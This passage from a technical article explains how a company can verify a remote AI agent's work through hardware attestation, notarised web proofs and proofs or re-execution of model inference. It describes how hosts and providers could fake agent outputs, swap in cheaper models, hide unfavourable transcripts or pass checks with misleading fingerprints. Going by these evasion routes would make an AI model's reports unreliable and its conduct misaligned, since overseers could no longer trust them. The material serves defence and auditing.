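Attestation would therefore take about 26 seconds for a first job and about 0.2 seconds for the next. A separate test on simulated websites excluded measurement time. In that test, Omega was on average 36% slower than ordinary software containers and 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines. It was 5% to 20% faster per step than separate confidential machines.

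The policies are probably the most useful part for someone who hires a remote agent. A user can specify which tools and other agents an agent may contact, which arguments it may send and how many times it may call a function. Omega checks each call outside the agent's reach, records it in a log that reveals tampering, and returns the relevant part of the log with the result. If the bookkeeping agent made each register lookup as a tool call, the log would show whether it had made 200 lookups or only 20, and the attestation would show that genuine Omega software had written the log. The purchasing company could also limit the agent to one payment notice, so that it couldn't send more even if someone manipulated it.

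Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that if a user accepts a valid report, the user's result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware attestation works and that the connection to the store of approved software is secure.

The prototype that Bodea and colleagues measured lacks the design's processor-level separation between agents and its trusted start-up procedure, both of which matter for security. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the time for a task, but they give no comparable figure for the start-up procedure, so the full system may take longer to start than the prototype did.

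### What AI services let outsiders check in 2026

Most commercial services that use trusted execution environments (TEEs) advertise that the provider can't read the customer's data. The attestations that support this privacy claim can also help a caller find out which software handled its request. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), a full check by an outsider requires the source code, the expected measurement of the finished program, an attestation from the machine and a public log of what ran when. Few providers offer all four.

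*OpenPcc* compares the published designs of three large companies. Apple puts the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, so researchers can inspect what runs there, but it doesn't publish enough of the source code and build process for them to rebuild the images. Google had published neither the code nor the finished programs for its Private AI Compute service, and Anthropic had published neither for a confidential design it described in a 2025 paper. *OpenPcc* presents a competing system, but it is fair to judge the designs by what the companies publish, because without code or programs an outsider has nothing to compare a measurement with.

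The competing system runs on ordinary commercial processors from Intel and Nvidia, and its code is public. In tests with a small Llama model, it added under 10% to the time the GPU needed to process a request, on top of the delay from the secure hardware itself. Openness therefore doesn't seem to add much computing time, although companies may have commercial reasons to avoid it.

Other large providers moved in this direction in the autumn. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. Cohere also plans to release the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private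 Inference*, says it runs in attested environments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, says it is in alpha, with no published price. How much outsiders can check will depend on whether OpenAI also publishes the software or its reference values.

Some smaller providers give more evidence with each call. On its *Private Inference* page, Phala promises an attestation of its gateway, a signed receipt and a reference to the attested session with the company that ran the model. The page lists the same format for seven providers, including Phala itself, NEAR AI and Tinfoil, so the purchasing company's software could use one set of checks for all of them.

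Someone still has to check the published code for faults, and the record of these checks is mixed. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala and NEAR AI. The company zkSecurity carried it out in 2025 on a shared component called dstack. He found no provider that rewards people for reporting flaws in this software. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August it noticed that some administrative functions needed no password, but it missed two other flaws, which an attacker used in November. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness in the encryption at Venice, a company that resells such services.

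A professional audit can find much more. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of Meta's system for summarising encrypted messages. The auditors found 28 problems before the launch, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor. A customer can't tell from an attestation whether a provider has had such an audit, so the customer has to ask for the report and check that it covers the version now running.

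### What hardware attestation can't rule out

Whoever checks an attestation has to trust the company behind the signing key. In Proof-of-Guardrail this is AWS, which also runs the machine. That is often acceptable, because the purchasing company mainly worries about the bookkeeping firm, and AWS has little to gain from helping one small customer cheat another. Apple, by contrast, designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so a customer who distrusts Apple gets no independent confirmation. With processors from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, one company vouches for the hardware and another provides the service. Even then, according to Sokolov, attestation shifts trust rather than removing the need for it.

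The machine's location matters too. Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in more ways, so a verifier might accept only particular machines rather than every one a manufacturer has made. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protection isn't designed to withstand every advanced physical attack, and that Meta had to add its own controls on which processors to trust.

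Researchers have published attacks that defeat some of these protections, including some in deployed products. AMD regularly issues security updates for its TEE firmware, so a verifier has to reject machines with out-of-date firmware even when their measurements are correct. After the audit, Meta changed its software to confirm from AMD's signed certificates that a processor has the required updates. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an IETF working group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol, to its standards for attested connections.

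Attestation doesn't detect changes to anything outside the measurement. In the WhatsApp system, the auditors found configuration files that the server loaded after the measurement, so a dishonest insider could have altered the system's behaviour while the attestation stayed valid. Meta now checks these files strictly. The first version also lacked a nonce from the client, and Meta added one. Similarly, in the invoice job, the bookkeeping firm might run exactly the approved program with a two-year-old copy of the supplier register. The purchasing company won't know unless the program includes the register's hash or date in what the TEE signs.

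The systems around the TEE can fail as well. On 1 June 2026, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the company's management software that had allowed an attacker to modify some customers' confidential machines. Phala patched it the same day and told affected customers to replace the machines and any secret keys stored in them. In November, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and he thinks a properly used TEE should have prevented the leak. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and its public figures show none after 11 November.

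Attestation also can't correct a flaw in the approved program. The attacker who reached NEAR AI's servers between 6 and 8 November ran malicious code through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running AI models, which was inside the TEE. The hardware had correctly measured the vulnerable software. Attestation can't correct ordinary mistakes either. If the bookkeeping firm's public program counts every failed lookup as a match, the TEE will sign the wrong number of mismatches along with the correct measurement. Attestation does make such a mistake easier to find, because anyone who reads the program can see how it treats failed lookups.

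Finally, agents depend on outside services that the agent's attestation doesn't cover. If the bookkeeping agent reads the supplier register from a website, the attested program will process whatever the website returns, including outdated or false entries. The program can also record that it passed the payment notice to an e-mail company and received a confirmation, but whether the notice reached the supplier depends on the e-mail company's systems.

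## Proving what a web service sent back

If the supplier register is a website, the bookkeeping agent's count of mismatches depends on the entries the site returned. The agent could send the purchasing company copies of those entries, but copies are easy to edit. A web proof, which is harder to dispute, lets a third party check that a particular web server sent particular data over an encrypted connection. The register's owner doesn't have to change anything on its server.

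### Why a saved transcript proves little

Encrypted web connections use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), the "s" in "https". The client checks the server's certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session. Each later message carries a checksum made with these keys, so the bookkeeping agent can tell whether anyone altered the register's reply on the way.

An outsider can't tell whether an agent has altered a web service's reply, because both ends of the TLS connection hold the same keys. As TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains, the agent could change the reply afterwards and compute a new checksum to match. Receipts protected by a shared HMAC key have the same weakness. A signature from the web service would solve the problem, but TLS doesn't require a server to sign the data it sends (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024, *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*).

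TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a transcript that a client made alone to a screenshot of a bank balance. For the transcript to be convincing, a second party has to take part while the connection is open. That party can't join later, because by then the client has all the keys and could have written anything in the transcript.

### A notary that can't read the data

The witness is usually called a notary. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes an open-source protocol, developed by a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, in which the notary helps to run the connection without reading it. The protocol uses secure multi-party computation, a method by which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For one register lookup, it works roughly like this:

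1. The bookkeeping agent and the notary open the connection together. Each holds a share of the session keys, and neither has the full set. To the register, this looks like an ordinary connection from the agent.
2. They encrypt the agent's request jointly, and the agent sends it. Only the agent can read the register's reply.
3. The agent makes commitments to the request and the reply. A commitment fixes data without revealing it, much like a hash of the data combined with a random value. The notary signs these commitments, along with one to the server's identity.
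4. The agent chooses which parts to reveal and proves that they match the commitments. This is called selective disclosure.
5. The purchasing company checks the notary's signature, the register's certificate and the revealed parts.

Selective disclosure lets the bookkeeping agent show the entry for one supplier and hide the password it used to log in. The agent can't change the entry, because the altered text wouldn't match the signed commitment. According to TLSNotary, the notary learns only the time of the session, the lengths of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption.

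If the purchasing company is online during the lookup, it can act as the witness itself and doesn't have to trust anyone else's signature. But an auditor who reads the transcript later has to trust whoever was the witness, because a dishonest notary could have helped the client invent the whole exchange. TLSNotary suggests asking several independent notaries for separately signed statements and accepting the data only if enough of them agree, so that a cheat would have to corrupt several notaries. Splitting one notary's work among several parties would be stronger still, but isn't yet practical.

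A caller can use the same method to prove what the remote party told it. If the purchasing agent contacts the bookkeeping firm over TLS with a notary present, it can later show an auditor that the firm's server replied "done, 3 mismatches". This works even if the firm doesn't issue signed receipts.

TLSNotary published its first beta release on 14 November 2026. It supports TLS 1.2 but not 1.3, so it can't connect to a server that accepts only the newer version. A roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab behind the project, lists the work on 1.3 as paused.

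### The cost of joint encryption

Running the connection jointly takes a lot of data. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), the client had to upload about 30 MB before the connection could even open, which takes some 52 seconds on a line with an upload speed of 5 megabits per second. The benchmarks compare this method with a lighter one, called proxy mode, for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply:

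| Simulated connection | Joint encryption | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fiber | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

In proxy mode, the notary passes encrypted messages between the client and the server. The client then proves in zero knowledge what the messages contained, so the notary doesn't see the text. The weak point is the notary's connection to the server. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker who can redirect it to an impostor of the website can fool the notary. Some websites also block requests from data centres, where a notary is likely to run. TLSNotary therefore recommends joint encryption when the stakes are high or the client has a strong reason to cheat.

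### Sending the request through a TEE

A TEE proxy is faster because it skips the joint encryption. The client sends its request to a program inside a TEE, and the program contacts the website, reads the reply and signs it. The hardware's attestation shows which program did this. But the program handles everything unencrypted, including any password or access key.

TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) discusses a company that made this switch. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, has to confirm that a user's bank payment happened. It used to rely on a form of web proof in which Peer alone held the signing key. It then moved the check into a TEE at AWS, which it says cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. A dishonest employee also can no longer simply sign for an invented payment, because AWS releases the key only to the attested program.

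In return, users now send their live login credentials to the TEE. Peer says the credentials stay in memory for about a second and users have the same privacy as before. TLSNotary disagrees, because the credentials used to go only to the bank and their privacy now depends on the hardware and AWS. TLSNotary admits it isn't neutral, but its point about the credentials seems right. It also notes that the 30 seconds came from an older system and that its own proxy mode takes under two seconds.

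This loss of privacy hardly matters for public data. If anyone can read the supplier register, the bookkeeping agent has no password to protect and could reasonably use a TEE proxy for its 200 lookups. With joint encryption and a separate connection for each supplier, the agent would have to upload about 6 GB. With a subscription database, though, the firm's login could leak if someone broke the TEE's protection.

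The notary can also run inside a TEE. It still can't read the messages, and the hardware makes it harder for the notary's operator to sign false statements. In one test of 32 messages, this increased the total time from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%.

### VET and the Agent Identity Document

That test comes from *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), which extends these methods from single web requests to an agent's whole record of work. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is designed to guard against a dishonest host, where the host is whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs. In the invoice job, this could be the bookkeeping firm. A dishonest host may swap the model, alter its inputs, make up outputs or hold back the ones it dislikes. Developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. VET assumes that outside services, such as the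 model provider, behave correctly and don't collude with the host.

The agent's operator first publishes an Agent Identity Document (AID). It lists the model and every tool, as an A2A Agent Card might, but adds how to check each one. For the bookkeeping agent, the entry for the model could contain:

- the model's name and the provider's web address
- hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies
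- the public key of the notary

The agent's identity is the hash of this document,

ID = H(AID),

so a different model or different request-building code gives a different ID. To check an output, the purchasing company verifies the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit the code named in the AID, and confirms that the output is the one in the reply. A host that typed in its own answer would have no notarised reply to match it.

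An agent can use a different kind of proof for each component. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined record is secure only against attackers that all the proofs can withstand. For example, if the register lookups go through a TEE proxy, someone who breaks the TEE can falsify the lookups even though the model's replies have web proofs.

They compared the main options as follows:

| Method | Suitable for | Whom the checker trusts | Time relative to a plain call |
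|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | Outside services | Chip maker, TEE and service | About 1× |
| Web proof | Outside services | Notary and service | 2–5× |
| Program inside a TEE | Local models and tools | Chip maker and TEE | 1–1.3× |
| Several parties repeat the work | Small programs with repeatable results | An honest majority | One run per party |
| Repeating the work only if challenged | Programs with repeatable results | An honest majority and a challenger | About 1× at best |
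| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Very small local models and tools | The cryptography | 100–10,000× |

Only the first two work with an ordinary commercial model service that won't change its systems. Most agents use such services, so VET concentrates on them.

### How much slower the calls become

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, with 500-byte requests and 1 KB replies. The figures in brackets compare each time with a direct call:

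| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
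| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

According to the paper's abstract, the overhead of web proofs is "typically under 3×". That is true of every first message in the table, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below 3×. Calls get slower because each request contains the whole conversation so far, so the notary has to help encrypt more text.

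The abstract's figure is fairer if read as an average over a conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a message took 4.2 seconds on average over 32 rounds, 2.3 times as long as a direct call. The ratios for the 32nd message may also be slightly too high, because their baseline is a short direct call, and a direct call with a long history could be slower.

The added seconds are probably more useful to an operator than the ratios. By the 32nd message, a web proof added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for each of the five models. The ratio for Mistral 3B is so high mainly because that model answers in under a second. An agent that summarises older parts of its conversation would keep the delay closer to that of the first message.

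These tests used fast machines in Google's cloud with a notary about 5 milliseconds away, so an agent on a home connection would do considerably worse. They also relied on an optimisation that opens a new connection for each message and prepares it while the previous one is still in use. This cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds, from 9.8 seconds for a single long connection carrying only six messages.

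### A trading agent with proofs

To try VET in practice, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It gets prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, prompts Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision, and trades on the exchange CoW Swap. With each decision, it submits proofs of the data and of the model's reply, which anyone can check against the agent's AID.

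The market data is public, so VeriTrade fetches it through a TEE proxy. The requests to Claude contain an access key and possibly private instructions, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for them. Decisions averaged 5.8 seconds with web proofs and 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy, over 20 runs each. The extra 1.6 seconds is easy to accept for an agent that trades occasionally, but not for one that competes on speed.

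The proofs let an investor confirm that the trade came from the declared model and not from an employee who overrode it, but they aren't evidence that the trade was good.

### Calls through a router

Agents often reach models and tools through a router such as OpenRouter, which holds the accounts with the providers and charges the agent for each call. The router can read every request and reply, and it could send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one or alter the answer. A web proof of the agent's connection to the router wouldn't reveal either change, because it would show only what the router sent back.

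Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrustedARI*, address this by making the agent and the router act together as one client of the provider. The agent receives the secrets from the opening of the connection, so it can check the provider's certificate itself. The key for encrypting requests stays split between the two. If *k* is that key and *p* a block of the request, the encrypted block is

*c* = AES(*k*, counter) ⊕ *p*, where *k* = *k*(agent) ⊕ *k*(router).

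AES is a standard encryption function, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The two parties compute *c* without either learning *k*. The agent contributes its prompt, the router contributes its access key for the provider, and neither sees the other's part. Padding also hides the length of each private part.

The router then gives the agent its share of a second key, the one for replies, so only the agent can read the reply. Because the router still needs to know how much to charge, the agent reports the billing figures, such as the number of tokens, with a zero-knowledge proof that they match the encrypted reply.

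*TrustedARI* reports in its abstract an average overhead of 0.19 seconds and 0.58 MB for building a request, but this covers only the step that assembles the request and hides the lengths of its parts. With the joint encryption included, a request took an average of 1.32 seconds of computation and 42.65 MB of data across ten real services, although the requests themselves averaged only 543 bytes. Sending that much data at 50 megabits per second would take about another seven seconds. Opening a connection took about 7 to 36 seconds, depending on the network, but the agent has to do this only once per provider. The billing proofs took 3.5 seconds each, and the agent can make them later in batches.

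Li and colleagues assume that the agent and the router follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data or would like to cheat on the bill. They expect mostly failed calls, rather than leaks or forged contents, if the router breaks the protocol while building a request, but their security proof doesn't cover that case. The provider must also be honest. If it runs a cheaper model than the one it advertises, the agent will receive that model's answer and every check will still pass.

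### False data and missing transcripts

Like attestation, a web proof can't correct outdated or false data from a website. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, notes that the notarised transcript is still valid in that case. At least the purchasing company can see that the mistake came from the register and not the bookkeeping firm.

The host can also choose which transcripts to show. Suppose the bookkeeping firm asks a model five times whether a blurred invoice matches the register, gets four answers of "no" and one of "yes", and submits only the "yes". The proof is genuine but doesn't reveal the other four attempts. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent this. VET also doesn't stop a host from presenting an old proof as new, so they suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random values.

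As with receipts, missing transcripts are easier to notice when the caller knows how many to expect. The purchasing company can ask for a proof of the register entry behind each of its 200 invoices, and a firm that had checked only 20 would have to make the other 180 lookups to supply them all.

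## Checking a computation by proof or by repeating it

The purchasing company could check whether there are three mismatches by repeating the whole comparison, using proofs of all 200 register entries and its own copies of the invoices. But if it had to redo the work, it would have had little reason to hire the bookkeeping firm. It would prefer a way to check the answer that takes less work than producing it did.

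Some results are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. Checking a count of mismatches has no obvious shortcut, because any of the 200 comparisons might be wrong. A checker can ask the firm for a mathematical proof of the result or repeat some of the work.

The proofs go back to the 1980s, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. In these, a checker asks a more powerful party random questions and has only a small chance of accepting a false claim. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy (1991) applied the idea to ordinary programs in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* and argued that one reliable PC could monitor a group of unreliable supercomputers. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2010), in *Non-Interactive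 Verifiable Computing*, considered a weak device that outsources computation to an untrusted worker, which is close to the purchasing company's position. The device does one large computation to prepare for each function and can then check many results with little computation.

### A sum-check example

Many modern proofs use the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in the early 1990s. It lets a checker confirm a long sum without adding up the terms. Suppose both sides know the formula

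g(x, y, z) = 2xy + 3yz + x,

and the party making the proof (the prover) claims that its values add up to 14 when x, y and z each take the values 0 and 1. Adding them directly means computing g eight times. In the protocol, both sides count only remainders after division by a prime number, here 101, though the numbers below happen to stay under it.

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up the terms for y and z, and sends the result, 8x + 3. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 11 = 14, as claimed.
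2. The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 5. Since 8 × 5 + 3 = 43, the prover now has to show that the terms with x = 5 add up to 43. It sends 23y + 10, and the checker confirms that 10 + 33 = 43.
3. The checker picks y = 3, which gives 23 × 3 + 10 = 79. The prover sends 9z + 35, and 35 + 44 = 79.
4. The checker picks z = 4, which gives 9 × 4 + 35 = 71. It then computes g(5, 3, 4) = 30 + 36 + 5 = 71 itself and accepts.

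The checker computed g once instead of eight times. With 30 variables, the sum would have over a billion terms, but the checker would still need only 30 rounds and one computation of g.

Now suppose the prover claims 15. The correct formula, 8x + 3, would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 9x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x will almost certainly give different values. With x = 5, the false formula gives 48 instead of 43, and the prover must defend another false claim. In the last step the checker computes g itself and sees that the numbers don't match. The prover escapes detection only if one of the random choices falls where a false line meets the true one, which has a probability of at most 3/101, or about 3%. Real systems use much larger primes, often with dozens of digits, so the chance is negligible.

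### From one sum to a whole program

A proof about a program extends this idea roughly as follows:

1. A compiler turns the program into simple equations, about one for each addition or multiplication. For the invoice job, some of them would require the mismatch counter to go up by one whenever a supplier's details differ from the register.
2. The prover runs the program, records every intermediate value and encodes the whole record as a polynomial, a formula like g but far larger. Changing one value in the record changes the polynomial at almost every point, so a few random points are enough to expose an error.
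3. The prover sends a short commitment, which fixes the polynomial before any questions arrive.
4. Sum-check or a similar protocol reduces the claim that all the equations hold to a claim about the polynomial at a few random points. The prover reveals those values and proves that they fit the commitment.
5. To avoid a live conversation, the prover derives each "random" question from a hash of everything it has sent so far. It can't choose convenient questions this way, and the result is a single file that anyone can check later.

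Such a file is called a SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides the prover's private data, by mixing random values into what the checker sees. If the bookkeeping firm used a confidential register, it could publish the register's hash and prove that the count is three without revealing any entries. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses such proofs for individual facts that one agent asserts to another. Each proof is tied to the exact question, a nonce, the action it authorises and the identities of both agents, so nobody can reuse it for a different deal. Even a compromised agent can't produce a valid proof of a false statement about the committed data, though it can still write a false message.

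The prover has to do much more computing to make a proof than to run the program. A simple program, such as the one that compares invoices with a register, would still be a good candidate, provided something else has already read the supplier's name and details from each document.

### Repeating all or part of the work

In re-execution, the purchasing company or an auditor it hires runs the same program on the same invoices and the same version of the register, then compares the outputs. This needs no special mathematics and catches any error in the run, but it doubles the computing work and requires access to the program and all its inputs.

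Accepting the result unless someone disputes it takes less computation. Suppose an auditor counts five mismatches and the firm insists on three. A referee asks both for their running count after invoice 100. If the counts agree, the referee looks in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each question halves the range, so within eight questions the referee finds one invoice on which the two disagree and has to check only that one. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Verde that does this for machine learning, recomputing only the operation where two runs diverge. The result stays provisional until the dispute period ends, and someone still has to repeat the whole job to find out whether there is anything to dispute. Grigor and colleagues point out that such schemes depend on financial incentives, typically a deposit that a cheat would lose.

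A client can also have several parties do the same job and accept the majority's answer. This multiplies the work by the number of parties, and a dishonest majority can get any answer accepted. If 30 of 100 checkers are dishonest and each job goes to five chosen at random, dishonest checkers will be the majority about 16% of the time.

Random sampling is usually the most practical choice for a job like the invoices. The firm first has to send its verdict on each invoice, because the total alone gives the checker nothing to sample. It must also commit to the list before it learns which invoices the purchasing company will check, or it could do only those properly. If *w* of the 200 verdicts are wrong and the company repeats *n* comparisons, the chance of finding at least one error is

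P = 1 − C(200 − *w*, *n*) / C(200, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Wrong verdicts out of 200 | Chance of finding one by repeating 30 | Comparisons needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 190 |
| 2 | 28% | 155 |
| 10 | 81% | 51 |
| 20 | 97% | 27 |

Sampling catches widespread errors well but often misses rare ones. It can detect skipped work only when the skipping produces wrong answers. If the firm checked 20 invoices, marked the other 180 as matches without looking, and 178 of those happened to match, only two verdicts would be wrong. The company would have a 28% chance of noticing. Over ten similar jobs, the chance of catching the firm at least once would be about 96%.

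### Why language models rarely repeat exactly

Re-execution assumes that a second honest run gives the same output. A program that compares supplier numbers will give the same output each time, but a language model often won't. One reason is that models usually choose their words partly at random. A provider can make these choices repeatable by sharing the seed, the number that determines them.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. When a language model rates two words almost equally, a small rounding difference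 can change which one it picks, and everything after that word may then differ too.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model processed the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely word. Special software can make runs identical on one type of hardware, but commercial providers tend to mix hardware and software, so in practice a checker has to decide how much variation to accept as normal.

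A checker can avoid the worst of the problem by evaluating the provider's answer instead of generating a new one. It gives its own copy of the model the question and the full answer, then checks how well each word fits the model's predictions. One early difference then can't make the later text diverge. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the words at once instead of one after another.

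### Rechecking with a copy of the model

Karvonen and colleagues built their method, Token-DiFR, on this principle. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. Under a common way of choosing, the software adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total,

z = ℓ + T × (noise from the seed),

where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output should be. The checker knows the seed, so it can add exactly the same noise. It then computes

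δ = z(checker's choice) − z(provider's choice).

Suppose the checker's copy gives "mismatch" a total of 4.5 and "match" 4.4, but the provider wrote "match". Rounding could easily explain this difference of 0.1, but not a difference of 3 or a long series of smaller differences. The method averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a limit set from honest runs.

The main test was for quantization, which means storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. This saves the provider money but can make the answers worse. For three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Subtler changes, such as storing only the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took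 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model, the basic score failed to detect a slightly wrong temperature when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, because the differences among those runs were just as large.

The provider does no extra work if it already lets customers set the seed. The checker needs the weights, the seed and a trusted setup for running the model, so in practice the check works for published models and for a provider's own quality control. Quality control matters because many faults aren't deliberate. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

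The checker needs far less text if the provider sends more data. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider adds a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But the fingerprint shows only that the correct model processed the text, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send a valid fingerprint.

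VeriLLM uses a similar comparison in a network where strangers rent out their computers. One machine answers the question, and several others, which also hold the weights, recheck the answer in parallel. Since most answers are computed honestly, a lazy checker might approve everything without looking. To prevent this, each checker must commit to its own internal values before a random draw determines which of them it has to reveal. A checker that skipped the work can't produce matching values and loses a deposit.

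The test of VeriLLM with Qwen2.5-7B also shows the effect of rounding differences. When an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 ran the same model, only 1,240 of 3,584 internal values matched exactly. When the Nvidia card ran a quantized version, only 29 matched. The two cases are easy to tell apart, even though neither produced a complete match.

A 128-token reply took 1.37 seconds, including 33 milliseconds to recheck it and 15 to record the outcome on a blockchain, which together made up 3.5% of the total. The paper also reports an overhead of 0.78% of inference time, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because rechecking alone took 2.6% of inference time. Both overhead percentages measure delay, not total computation, which grows with each additional checker.

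VeriLLM assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, though not necessarily most of the panel drawn for a given job. A provider whose answer was rejected can appeal to a larger group of checkers, which protects honest providers from a dishonest panel. But a cheating provider whose answer was wrongly approved has no reason to appeal, so the design relies on an honest checker to submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error. Wang and colleagues themselves describe such proofs as impractical for large models.

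### Audits of randomly chosen requests

Companies that sell access to their best models usually keep the weights secret, so customers can't check a reply by rerunning the model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) gets around this by using proofs to check a sample of replies. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model. With every reply, it also returns a commitment to the scores behind each choice of token, which takes at most about 1 KB of storage per token. An auditor sends questions that look like any customer's, then reveals itself after receiving a reply and asks for a proof.

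The provider recomputes the reply at full precision and proves how far the committed scores lie from the recomputed ones. It doesn't have to prove that they are identical, so rounding isn't a problem. With Llama 3 70B, the scores from honest runs differed noticeably at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit numbers and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. The auditor learns the differences in scores but never sees the weights.

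One audited reply gives weak evidence of quantization. Across four models and three sets of questions, the method flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit replies, and between 42% and 99% of replies from a substituted model. But a provider saves little by cheating rarely. If it cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

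N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

This number is tiny for a service that answers millions of requests a day but large for the purchasing company, which would probably have to rely on an auditor acting for many customers. The calculation also assumes that the provider cheats customers at random. A provider that gave only its smallest customers the cheaper model could stay well below 10%.

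Ordinary requests became at most 1% slower. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal, so a reply that usually takes five seconds would take at least 33 minutes. The few thousand honest requests that Guo and colleagues tested produced no false alarms, so they used a statistical model to estimate the false alarm rate, which they put below 1 in 100,000.

According to the abstract, the method needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype generated its proofs in an Intel TEE. A cryptographic proof could replace the TEE but would require more computation. For now, the auditor needs the model's commitment and the limits for an honest run, and must trust Intel's chip.

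### Proofs that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of every reply would need neither a copy of the weights nor trusted hardware. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains why these proofs take so much computation for language models. Proof systems work with addition and multiplication of whole numbers, as in the sum-check example, but models use fractions, and many of their steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, aren't sums or products.

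Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, a system first published in March, handles those steps with tables of 65,536 precomputed values. The prover shows that each result is in the table. NanoZK also splits the model into layers and proves each one separately. If *h*ₖ stands for the values that leave layer *k*, and *W*ₖ for the layer's weights, each proof shows that

*h*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*h*ₖ₋₁; *W*ₖ).

The prover commits to every *h*ₖ, and each layer's output commitment must equal the next layer's input commitment. Several machines can therefore work on different layers at once, and a provider can't substitute other values between layers. The checker needs the published commitment to the weights, the question (or a commitment to it), the answer and the proofs. The proofs total about 83 KB for a 12-layer model.

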